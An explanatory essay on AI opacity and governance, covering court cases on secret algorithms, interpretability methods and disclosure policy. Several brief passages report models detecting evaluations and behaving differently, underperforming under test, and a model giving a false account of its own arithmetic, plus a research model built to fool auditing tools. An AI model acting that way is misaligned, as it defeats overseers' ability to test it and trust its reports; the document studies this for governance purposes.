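# The black box problem in AI and operational transparency as a governance objective

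## What makes an AI system a black box

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings they cannot follow. Much of present-day artificial intelligence fits this description. A chatbot's user sees the question and the answer, but the chatbot produces that answer through billions of multiplications and additions. Nobody, including the engineers who built it, can fully explain why these calculations led to that answer and not another. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) compares such systems to the behaviourist view of the human mind as a closed box between inputs and outputs.

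Opacity is a broader term than "black box", covering any condition in which people who need to know how a system works, or how an organisation made and used it, cannot find out. It comes in degrees, and *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which deals mainly with military AI, adopts Kempt's definition of it as "the degree of unknown elements in a machine". Some of these elements are unknown because of the mathematics, and others because a company withholds what it knows. The usual proposed remedy is transparency, which a few governments have begun to make routine by having specified information go to specified recipients at set times.

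### How developers train, evaluate and deploy a model

Most of the debate concerns general-purpose models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can write, summarise, program and answer questions without being designed separately for each task. Engineers do not write the rules that such a model follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research synthesis that more than 100 experts helped prepare, describes a neural network as layers of connected units, called neurons because they are loosely modelled on brain cells. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes on a new number.

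Training sets the weights. The network makes a guess, which for a language model is the next fragment of a text. An algorithm then measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. In pre-training, developers repeat this procedure over billions or trillions of examples from data they have collected and filtered, much of it from the internet. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with chosen examples, human ratings and tasks whose answers a computer can check. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, so few organisations do it. Those that train the most capable models are called frontier developers, though each law sets its own threshold for the term.

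An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. It may consist of exam questions, programming tasks, or attempts to get the model to help with a crime. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them. They usually report some of the results in a model card, which is published with the model, or in a system card, which covers the whole product. Many also publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A third-party evaluation is one that an outside organisation conducts or reviews.

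Deployment puts the model to use. The developer first combines it with other components, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests, to make an AI system. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system. The organisation that puts a system to use is its deployer. This may be the developer itself or another organisation, such as a shop that runs a customer-service bot on another company's model. Some developers release the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model), while others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests through an interface. In internal deployment, developers use their models for their own research, engineering and operations, sometimes before anyone outside the organisation knows the models exist.

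The stages overlap because developers often train and test a model further after it goes on sale. Each stage still produces its own kind of record, and the developer holds nearly all of these records, which cover what went into the data, what the tests found, who uses the system and what has gone wrong.

### Three forms of opacity

The standard account of why algorithms are opaque comes from Jenna Burrell, who in 2016 separated three causes that people had tended to treat as one: deliberate secrecy, readers' lack of technical skill, and the nature of machine learning itself when it works at a useful scale.

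The simplest cause of opacity is secrecy. COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a fairly ordinary statistical model that its maker protects as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method. It let judges keep consulting the scores but required written warnings and barred the scores from determining a sentence. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that any reviewer with statistical training could assess the tool if its maker gave them access. Forced disclosure would remove most or all of this kind of opacity.

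People may also be unable to understand a system because they lack technical skill. A company can publish all of its code, and most citizens and many judges may still not understand it. Burrell called this technical illiteracy, and education or expert intermediaries can reduce it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* objects that the label is too narrow, since people face practical limits other than illiteracy. The objection seems right, because a soldier with seconds to act on a machine's recommendation cannot examine the software, however well the soldier understands it.

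Even if the company hides nothing and the reader is an expert with plenty of time, some opacity remains because of the method itself. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) calls this opacity intrinsic to the complexity of AI systems, "not merely a product of secrecy or inadequate documentation".

### Why visible weights can fail to explain

Take an old-fashioned credit score with two inputs:

score = 500 + 2 × (income in thousands) − 40 × (missed payments)

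An applicant with an income of 30,000 and one missed payment scores 520. A second missed payment lowers the score to 480. For an applicant who earns 90,000, the same change lowers the score from 640 to 600. The loss is 40 points each time because the weight of −40 means the same thing for every applicant, so anyone who can read the formula can tell how a missed payment affects the score.

Now take a very small neural network, with inputs x1 and x2 and two neurons between the inputs and the output:

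h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

output = h1 + h2

The expression max(0, …) means that the neuron outputs the sum inside if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each of the network's six weights is either 1 or −1. The table shows what happens when x1 rises by 1 from two different starting points.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
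| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The increase in x1 raises the output from 2 to 3 when the inputs start at (3, 1), but lowers it from 2 to 1 when they start at (1, 3). This happens because x1 enters one neuron with a weight of 1 and the other with a weight of −1, and the value of x2 helps determine which neuron is switched on. No individual weight therefore shows whether x1 will raise or lower the output, even though all the weights are visible.

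A patient reader can work out that this network calculates the distance between two numbers, but only by studying the whole arrangement, and the work grows quickly with size. Each pattern of switches, on or off, turns the network into a different linear formula. Two neurons allow at most four patterns, ten allow 1,024, and three hundred allow about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real network never reaches most of these patterns, and language models generally use smoother switches, but they also have billions of weights, and the largest have trillions.

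A person chose the six weights above for a purpose, but training sets the weights of a real model, and the developer knows the training procedure but not what purpose each weight serves. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes inference-opacity, which concerns how a trained network gets from an input to an output, from training-opacity, which concerns how the network came to be that way. Bengio and colleagues report that even developers often struggle to predict how and why models acquire new capabilities.

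In October 2026, researchers began to dispute publicly how deep this opacity goes. Work in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computation produces its outputs, had long suggested that single neurons were mostly unreadable. A 2023 project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who founded that project and now works at the AI company Goodfire, has since changed position. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, and offers this as a working hypothesis. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). MIT Technology Review gathered further replies, summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), including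 one from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

The two percentages are less contradictory than they look because they appear to measure different things. One of Cammarata's neurons responds to mentions of the Titanic. That finding explains what activates the neuron, but not yet what the rest of the network does with the signal, and Cammarata agrees that the importance of combinations of neurons is an open question. The parts of a network may well be easier to understand than most researchers thought, but nobody has shown that this is true of the network as a whole.

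### The opaque model and the opaque developer

Burrell's causes of opacity suggest that an outsider may be unable to see into either the model, a mathematical object that is hard to understand, or the developer, an organisation that knows a good deal but has published only some of it. People often use "black box" for both, and the confusion matters because a remedy for one can leave the other just as opaque.

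When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, run it and inspect every number in it, but understanding lags behind this access. The situation is the same as with the six weights above, repeated many billions of times. *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (Henry, 2026), a blog post, compares this to the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does.

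Even if a perfect theory of neural networks could translate any set of weights into plain English, outsiders could not apply it to a model whose weights they do not have. With the weights, they would still not learn which tests the developer ran and left out of its report, how many complaints it received last month, or what it does with unreleased models, because these are facts about the organisation. Bengio and colleagues find that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard, evaluate and deploy most of the advanced models, and least of all about internal deployment. They accept that companies sometimes need to withhold information to protect trade secrets, but note that this makes the models harder for independent researchers to study.

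A law can make a company disclose only what it knows. Rost develops this point by comparing six governance arrangements, from those for sentencing tools to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. Rost argues that disclosure restores oversight when the obstacle is trade secrecy, but becomes less effective as systems become more capable than their overseers, since some recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. This difficulty would remain even with full access to the weights and training logs. Rost presents the pattern as a hypothesis, and that caution is warranted because one person rated all six cases and the arrangements for the most capable systems also happen to be the weakest in design.

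### Transparency and its neighbours

Several terms in this field have different meanings but are easily confused. An example helps to distinguish them. A bank buys a model from a developer, uses it to decide on loans, and refuses an applicant.

Transparency is the degree to which information about the system and its developer is available to people outside the developer. A disclosure is a piece of information given to a particular audience, such as the error rates for applicants of different ages, sent to the banking regulator. A company can make many disclosures and add little to transparency if they are vague or late. A disclosure is meaningful when it is specific, checkable and early enough to change a decision that its recipient can make. The regulator can act on error rates by age group but can do very little with a statement that the developer takes fairness seriously.

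In the same case, interpretability would mean tracing how the network turned the applicant's details into a refusal. Disclosure shares knowledge that someone already has, while interpretability researchers try to produce knowledge that even the developer may lack.

An explanation is an account of why the system gave a particular output, such as a letter that attributes a loan refusal to missed payments. It may not match the actual computation. Someone who had seen the two-neuron network only at (3, 1) might explain that a higher x1 raises the output, which is correct there but wrong at (1, 3). Many explanation tools build a simpler model and describe that instead of the original. *Brokerage in the Black Box* warns that these simpler models leave out interactions between inputs and give an "ersatz understanding". Asking the original model to explain itself does not solve the problem. *On Humphreys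 Opacity Reverse Engineering and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026), an essay on the philosophy blog Crooked Timber, observes that a language model has no clear access to its own workings either. Its answer to "why did you refuse this loan?" is another output that needs explaining as much as the refusal does.

Rost uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which has three conditions: others can observe the conduct, a competent body can require a justification of it, and that body can impose consequences. Rost's example of all three is the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices. The agency reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, hears argument in advisory committees and can order a recall. In the loan case, the error rates meet only the first condition. They make the system more transparent, but nobody is accountable for it unless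 the regulator can also summon the bank or the developer to answer for the error rates and compel changes.

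## Why opacity is a problem for governance

Opacity becomes a governance problem when it stops people from doing their jobs or using their rights. If a bank uses an AI system to refuse someone a loan, that person cannot contest the refusal without knowing its basis. The bank, which deploys the system but bought it from a developer, cannot judge whether the system suits its customers. A regulator cannot verify the developer's claims about the system, and a policymaker considering a new rule lacks the evidence to write it. The problem for the affected person is the best documented, because courts have had to rule on it.

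### The person affected

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences after a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the less severe charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a proprietary program for predicting reoffending, which rated Loomis high risk on all three of its ten-point scales. The judge cited the scores, among other reasons, when ruling out probation, and imposed consecutive sentences totalling six years of confinement and five of supervision.

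Loomis argued that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, gave him a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he could not check the accuracy of a score when its maker, Northpointe, treated the calculation as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis had seen the same scores as the judge and could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the COMPAS report, such as how many times the police had arrested him. The court added that he was free to argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong.

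This reasoning deals with errors in the inputs but not with errors in the calculation. In the earlier credit score example, the applicant could confirm an income of 30,000 and one missed payment, but could not find out that a missed payment lowers the score by 40 points. The same problem arose in the case itself, where the parties disagreed about how COMPAS takes gender into account. Loomis argued that it treated gender as a cause of crime, while the State said it only compared each offender with others of the same gender. Neither side could prove its account because the method was secret. The court allowed the use of gender, reasoning that it made the scores more accurate, but did not establish which account was right.

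The court required that judges be warned in writing that Northpointe has not disclosed how it weighs the factors, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have questioned how the tool classifies minority offenders. Such warnings may make a judge more careful, but they do not help anyone find a mistake in a particular score. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, partly because the trial judge had said it would have been the same without COMPAS. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's page on *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

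A month earlier, a federal court in Texas had been more sympathetic to a similar complaint. Houston's school district rated its teachers partly by "value-added" scores, which estimate how much a teacher has improved pupils' test results relative to the state average. The software company SAS calculated the scores with secret algorithms. The district made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract, and aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued.

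In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. A score could be wrong because of a typing mistake or a fault in the code. The teachers' expert witness could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the code than any teacher would get. The district also would not promptly correct a score it knew to be wrong. It had told teachers that changing one score meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might alter everyone else's score. The judge concluded that a teacher would need the data behind every score to verify her own.

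The judge relied on a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and could not test the urine samples themselves because the samples no longer existed. An appeals court had overturned the dismissals, holding that a general description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute for a chance to test the samples. Houston's teachers had likewise received general descriptions of the scoring method. The judge wrote that if a public agency's use of a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact", and he did not order SAS to publish its algorithms.

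The ruling only allowed the due process claim to go to trial, and the teachers lost on their other claims. On one of those, the judge held that the scores were a rational way to pursue effective teaching even if all the criticisms of them were true, because the constitution lets governments use blunt tools. The parties settled that October. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" scores as a basis for dismissal. The American Federation of Teachers, the union's parent body, said that this ended such dismissals in practice because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

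The two American cases were decided differently largely because the scores carried different weight. The judge who sentenced Loomis had other reasons for the sentence, whereas Houston had treated the score itself as a reason for dismissal. Neither court recognised a general right to an explanation.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a fully automated decision with significant effects can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified in court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her little more than that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

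In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that CK could require an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. The court reasoned that this right exists to let people give their view of a decision and contest it, which they can do only if they understand the reasons for it. The agency could therefore not meet its duty by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, since neither would be concise and intelligible enough. The court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result.

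For example, suppose a lender using the credit score formula requires 540 points. An applicant with an income of 30,000 and one missed payment scores 520, and the lender can explain that without the missed payment the score would have been 560 and the loan approved. If the applicant did pay on time, they now know what to dispute. A company can explain a neural network's decision in the same way, by changing one input and running the model again, even if nobody knows what the individual weights do. However, the explanation is valid only for that applicant, because the same change can have the opposite effect from another starting point, as in the two-neuron network.

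The Court of Justice also held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access to their data when access would compromise a company's trade secrets. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. In the Wisconsin case, Northpointe had faced no such demand, and the court ruled without knowing how COMPAS weighed its factors.

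### The deployer

Houston's school district knew hardly more about the algorithm than its teachers did. SAS refused to reveal it to the district, which admitted that it neither checked the scores nor paid anyone else to check them. The district was therefore ending careers based on scores it could not itself defend. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) observe in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that public agencies mostly treat buying such systems as a routine operational matter, when little is known about how well they can judge what they are buying.

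A deployer also needs to know whether a system suits the intended use. Northpointe designed COMPAS to help prison and probation staff decide on treatment and supervision, but Wisconsin's judges were using it in sentencing, which also has to punish and deter. COMPAS compares each defendant with a national sample, and by 2016 Wisconsin had not completed a study of the scores' accuracy for its own population. At the hearing, the justices repeatedly asked both sides how the program worked and got few answers. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, called the court's lack of understanding "a significant problem". The court could have learned more by granting Northpointe's request to submit a brief about the tool, but it had refused. Abrahamson thought it should have agreed, despite the company's financial interest.

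Buyers of general-purpose models face a harder version of this problem because they often adapt the model before using it. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers had trained further to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. A company that made its customer-service bot friendlier could introduce the same fault, and the developer's published test scores would not reveal it. Buyers therefore need test results for their own version and users, and may have to produce some of them themselves.

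### The regulator

Regulators need some way to tell which of the many claims they receive from companies are true. CK's case shows how an authority can fail at this. In 2019, an Austrian federal court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained its score properly. CK asked the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, to make the company comply. The city refused, saying the company had already done enough, although it had provided no further information since the decision.

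CK then went to another court, which appointed an expert to determine what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company was also to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. With that material, a specialist could recalculate CK's score and see whether the company had treated other people the same way.

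Most customers could do little with such a list, and the Court of Justice did not require the company to send all of it to CK. The person affected needs a short explanation that a layperson can understand. An authority or anyone else verifying that explanation also needs the technical detail it leaves out, because the explanation alone does not prove that it is accurate.

The same need arises with the most capable AI models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, finds "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. It recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information about their systems and independent parties can check their safety claims.

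Verification is harder here than for a credit score. Many mature safety-critical industries have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but Bengio and colleagues report that nobody can yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Many tests do not measure what they are supposed to, and models sometimes perform worse under evaluation than elsewhere. A regulator with all of a developer's test results might therefore still not know whether a model is safe. Without those results, the regulator cannot tell whether the developer ran the tests it describes or left out the worst results.

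### The policymaker

Bengio and colleagues divide the difficulties policymakers face into four categories, two of which concern missing knowledge. One is gaps in scientific understanding. For example, nobody knows why a model gave a particular answer or how well a laboratory test predicts behaviour in everyday use. The other is information asymmetries, where developers know things that outsiders do not, such as what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests.

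Lawmakers can make a company disclose only what it knows. If they required a full explanation of every output, companies would probably give explanations that sound plausible but may not be true. Lawmakers could instead require companies to hand over internal test results, which already exist.

Secrecy also slows scientific research. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the cost of developing leading models has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, which makes independent replication too expensive for most researchers. Developers also have internal models that are more capable than any available to the public. Studies have found that filtering training data can prevent a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, for example about biological threats, but outsiders struggle to study how this works in leading models because companies disclose so little about their data.

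Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may adopt a useless or harmful rule, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Some rules, for instance, apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, so the amount used in training has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

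Evidence is patchy even for harms that are already happening. There are many documented cases of AI-assisted fraud and blackmail, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) warns public institutions against both dismissing such harms because the data are incomplete and claiming more certainty than the data allow. It suggests treating news reports of AI incidents as an early warning. But these reports are a poor basis for estimating frequency because the amount of coverage varies considerably between topics and over time.

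One response to the dilemma is to begin with rules that produce evidence. Bommasani and colleagues recommend several such policies, including a system for reporting harmful incidents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls on policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers, which several jurisdictions have begun to require. Researchers stand to gain from more data, and reporting takes companies time and money. But a reporting rule is easier to justify on weak evidence than a ban or a licensing scheme, because it restricts developers less and the reports can show whether stricter rules are needed.

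### Are people and medicines any less opaque?

Society already tolerates a good deal of opacity in human decisions. Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. A loan officer may decide within seconds, swayed by an applicant's clothes, and later offer a respectable reason for the decision. The officer may sincerely believe that reason, since people are often wrong about their own motives. Even a careful judge's reasons justify the decision without describing the mental processes that produced it. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that explanations of algorithmic decisions should likewise give reasons people can use, and should not usually try to describe the system's "architectural innards".

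Zerilli and colleagues take a more moderate position than some readers have thought. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, presents their position as an argument against demanding more transparency from opaque AI. They do call some of these demands misguided, but they also support a legal right to an explanation and say that their concern is with its form. The Court of Justice took a similar view of the form when it preferred an intelligible account to a formula. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard, arguing that algorithms should be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation.

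The comparison with human judgement also leaves out the institutions that check human decisions. A judge may have hidden motives, but must give reasons on the record. A higher court can then examine whether the facts and the law support those reasons, without any theory of how the judge's brain works. Houston's teachers had a right to a hearing and to cross-examine witnesses, but these rights were of little use against a score that no witness could reproduce. A fault in a widely used model can also affect every organisation that relies on it, whereas one prejudiced loan officer affects only the applicants at one branch.

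A stronger objection comes from medicine, where doctors knowingly use treatments that nobody can fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, accepts that the most powerful machine learning methods often trade explanation for accuracy, but argues that medicine has long done the same. If a treatment demonstrably works, patients benefit from it whether or not anyone knows why. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* counters that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems. This is a fair point about whether doctors will use a system, but it does not show that an unexplained system is unsafe.

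Medicine can tolerate unexplained treatments because it has other protections. Trials compare patients who receive a drug with patients who do not, medical records help to reveal side effects that the trials missed, and injured patients can sue. AI has only weak equivalents so far. Bommasani and colleagues contrast medicine's randomised trials with the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. The Houston judge noted that most states have standards to ensure accurate drug testing, but that none yet existed for value-added scores. Bengio and colleagues write that liability for harm from AI is also uncertain, because responsibility is spread among developers, deployers and users, and because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risks. Opacity therefore weakens liability, one of the protections meant to compensate for it.

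COMPAS shows that evidence of a program's performance can nevertheless partly substitute for an explanation. The news organisation ProPublica analysed data on 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that the program was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high risk than white ones. Northpointe disputed the analysis. A New York state study found the program's accuracy satisfactory. In California, a 2007 review found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners, but a 2010 study found that the general scale met the conventional standard and the scale for violence did not. The findings are mixed, but they gave the Wisconsin court specific evidence to weigh. Researchers could test the program's predictions without its secret formula because they needed only the scores and a record of who had reoffended.

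Evidence of this kind suits deployers, regulators and policymakers, who mostly want to know how a system performs over many cases. It is less useful to someone in Loomis's position, because an accuracy rate for thousands of defendants does not show whether one defendant's score is right. Someone also has to supply this evidence. A drug company may sell a medicine without being able to explain how it works, but only after giving the regulator its trial results. An AI developer that asks for the same tolerance would have to hand over its test results and failure records, including unfavorable ones.

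## What can be learned by looking inside a model

Performance records do not explain a model's individual decisions, so researchers have tried several ways to explain them. Some build models simple enough for a person to follow. Others calculate how much each input contributed to a result, trace the computation inside a network, or have the model write out its reasoning. A regulator who receives such an explanation needs to know how often explanations of that type are wrong and whether anyone would notice the errors.

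### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for simple models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Rudin objects to the explanation tools mentioned earlier, which describe a black box with a second, simpler model. The two models cannot always agree, or nobody would need the black box. If they agree for 90% of defendants, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and no defendant can tell which group they are in.

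As an alternative to COMPAS, Rudin presents a short list of rules that an algorithm derived from the Broward County data. It predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if the defendant is:

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant with four prior offences on file can see that the fourth one matters and check whether it is theirs. The first rule also shows that sex counts and in which direction, which Loomis and the State of Wisconsin could not establish about COMPAS. The rule may still be unfair, but a court could hear an argument about it.

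Rudin argues that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well on data arranged in meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests, although many people assume that a readable model must be less accurate. Companies still have a commercial reason to prefer complex models, since few customers would pay for three rules they could copy. Rudin therefore suggests barring black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model does the job equally well. A milder version would make anyone selling a black box report how accurate an interpretable model is on the same task. This looks easier to enforce, because any statistician with the data can check the reported accuracy.

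The argument is much weaker for photographs and text, because their raw inputs are pixels and word fragments, which mean almost nothing individually. Rudin and colleagues have built image classifiers that support each label by showing similar parts of earlier images, so the approach extends beyond tables. But nobody has built a readable model that can write, program and hold a conversation as current language models do. A regulator can reasonably ask a bank why it needs a black box to score loans, but asking a chatbot company the same question would achieve little because it has no readable alternative to offer.

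### Dividing the credit among the inputs

When a black-box model remains in use, the most common kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input (or "feature") a share of the credit for the result. Many attribution tools rely on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The tools treat the inputs as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

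Suppose a model's output rises 10 points above a baseline when the model has only input A, 20 points when it has only B, and 50 points when it has both. Together, the inputs add 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects, so the credit due to each one depends on which is added first. Shapley's solution is to average each input's credit over every possible order.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
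|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 | 40 |
| B, then A | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

A gets 20 points and B gets 30, which add up to the full 50. For n inputs, the share of input i is:

share of i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of the other inputs, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which the inputs in S come before i and the rest come after it. The second is what i adds when it joins the group. For A, this gives ½ × (10 − 0) + ½ × (50 − 20) = 20. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion groups, so practical tools such as SHAP usually estimate the shares.

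The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on what value replaces an absent input, and somebody has to choose that value. The two-neuron network from earlier, which calculates the distance between x1 and x2, outputs 2 at (3, 1). If an absent input counts as 0, x1 alone gives 3, x2 alone gives 1, and the formula assigns 2 points to x1 and none to x2. If an absent input counts as 3, the formula assigns none to x1 and 2 points to x2, although the network and its inputs are the same. Similarly, a lender might compare a refused applicant with the average applicant or with the average successful one, and could get different "main reasons" for the same refusal. A regulator can check the lender's arithmetic by recalculating the shares, but also has to ask why the lender chose that comparison.

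*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that attributions can mislead in worse ways. It examined methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. The researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned. A faithful map should have changed completely. Some methods passed this test, but the maps from others, including Guided Backpropagation, hardly changed. Those maps mostly traced the outlines of objects, which looked convincing to people but revealed little about the network.

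In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built a model designed to deceive. It classified real defendants in the COMPAS data by race alone. SHAP and LIME, another popular tool, run a model on many altered versions of a real record, and these often don't resemble any real person's record. The researchers added a component that recognised such records and applied a harmless rule to them. LIME then named an irrelevant input as the most important one. The trick worked less consistently against SHAP.

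A company with something to hide could therefore pass an inspection based only on these tools. An inspector who compared the model's decisions about real black and white defendants would be much harder to fool, because the company could not disguise those decisions. Attributions can help an honest developer find faults, but a regulator should treat them as leads to check against real outcomes.

### Tracing the computation inside a network

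Attribution tools compare a model's inputs with its outputs and mostly leave out what happens in between. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic tried to follow the intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its small commercial models.

One study begins with the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, though Cammarata has since disputed how common this is. The researchers train a substitute for the neurons, made of 30 million units called features. Only a few are active at any moment, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. To find out what a feature represents, the researchers read passages of text that activate it, then label it with a concept such as "Texas".

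The researchers then choose a prompt and calculate how strongly each active feature influences the others and the final answer. Removing the minor influences leaves a map called an attribution graph, which they simplify by grouping related features by hand. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one path in the graph leads from Dallas to Texas, which combines with the idea of a capital to produce Austin. Another, more direct path leads from Dallas to Austin.

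This is only a hypothesis about the original model, because the graph describes the substitute. The researchers tested it by intervening in the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than an attribution score, because the graph predicted a specific new answer and could have been wrong.

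The same method revealed an unexpected way of adding 36 and 59. One path in the network estimates the answer as "near 92". A parallel path works out the last digit, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates another for "the sum ends in 5". The network combines the two results to get 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it replied with the method taught in schools, saying it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph contains no sign of that method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately.

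The feature for adding 6 and 9 also appeared in places that do not look like arithmetic. In one, the model had to predict the publication year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It could do so by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, to get 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model changed its prediction to 1998, as expected if it was doing this addition.

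Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The substitute reproduces the model imperfectly, and nobody can interpret the part it misses. The method also doesn't explain what determines which earlier words the model attends to, which was a crucial step in one French example. The way the experiment works guarantees some agreement with the graph, so the researchers give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

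Even those changes need careful interpretation. In one experiment, the researchers turned requests for an antonym into requests for a synonym, but had to activate the synonym features at six times their usual strength. This shows that a feature can control the answer, but not that it normally does. In another, the researchers found that the model often picks a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it. They found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. When they inserted a different planned word into 25 poems, the line ended with that word in 70% of cases. The model clearly plans, but a regulator could not assume from this that it does so in any given poem.

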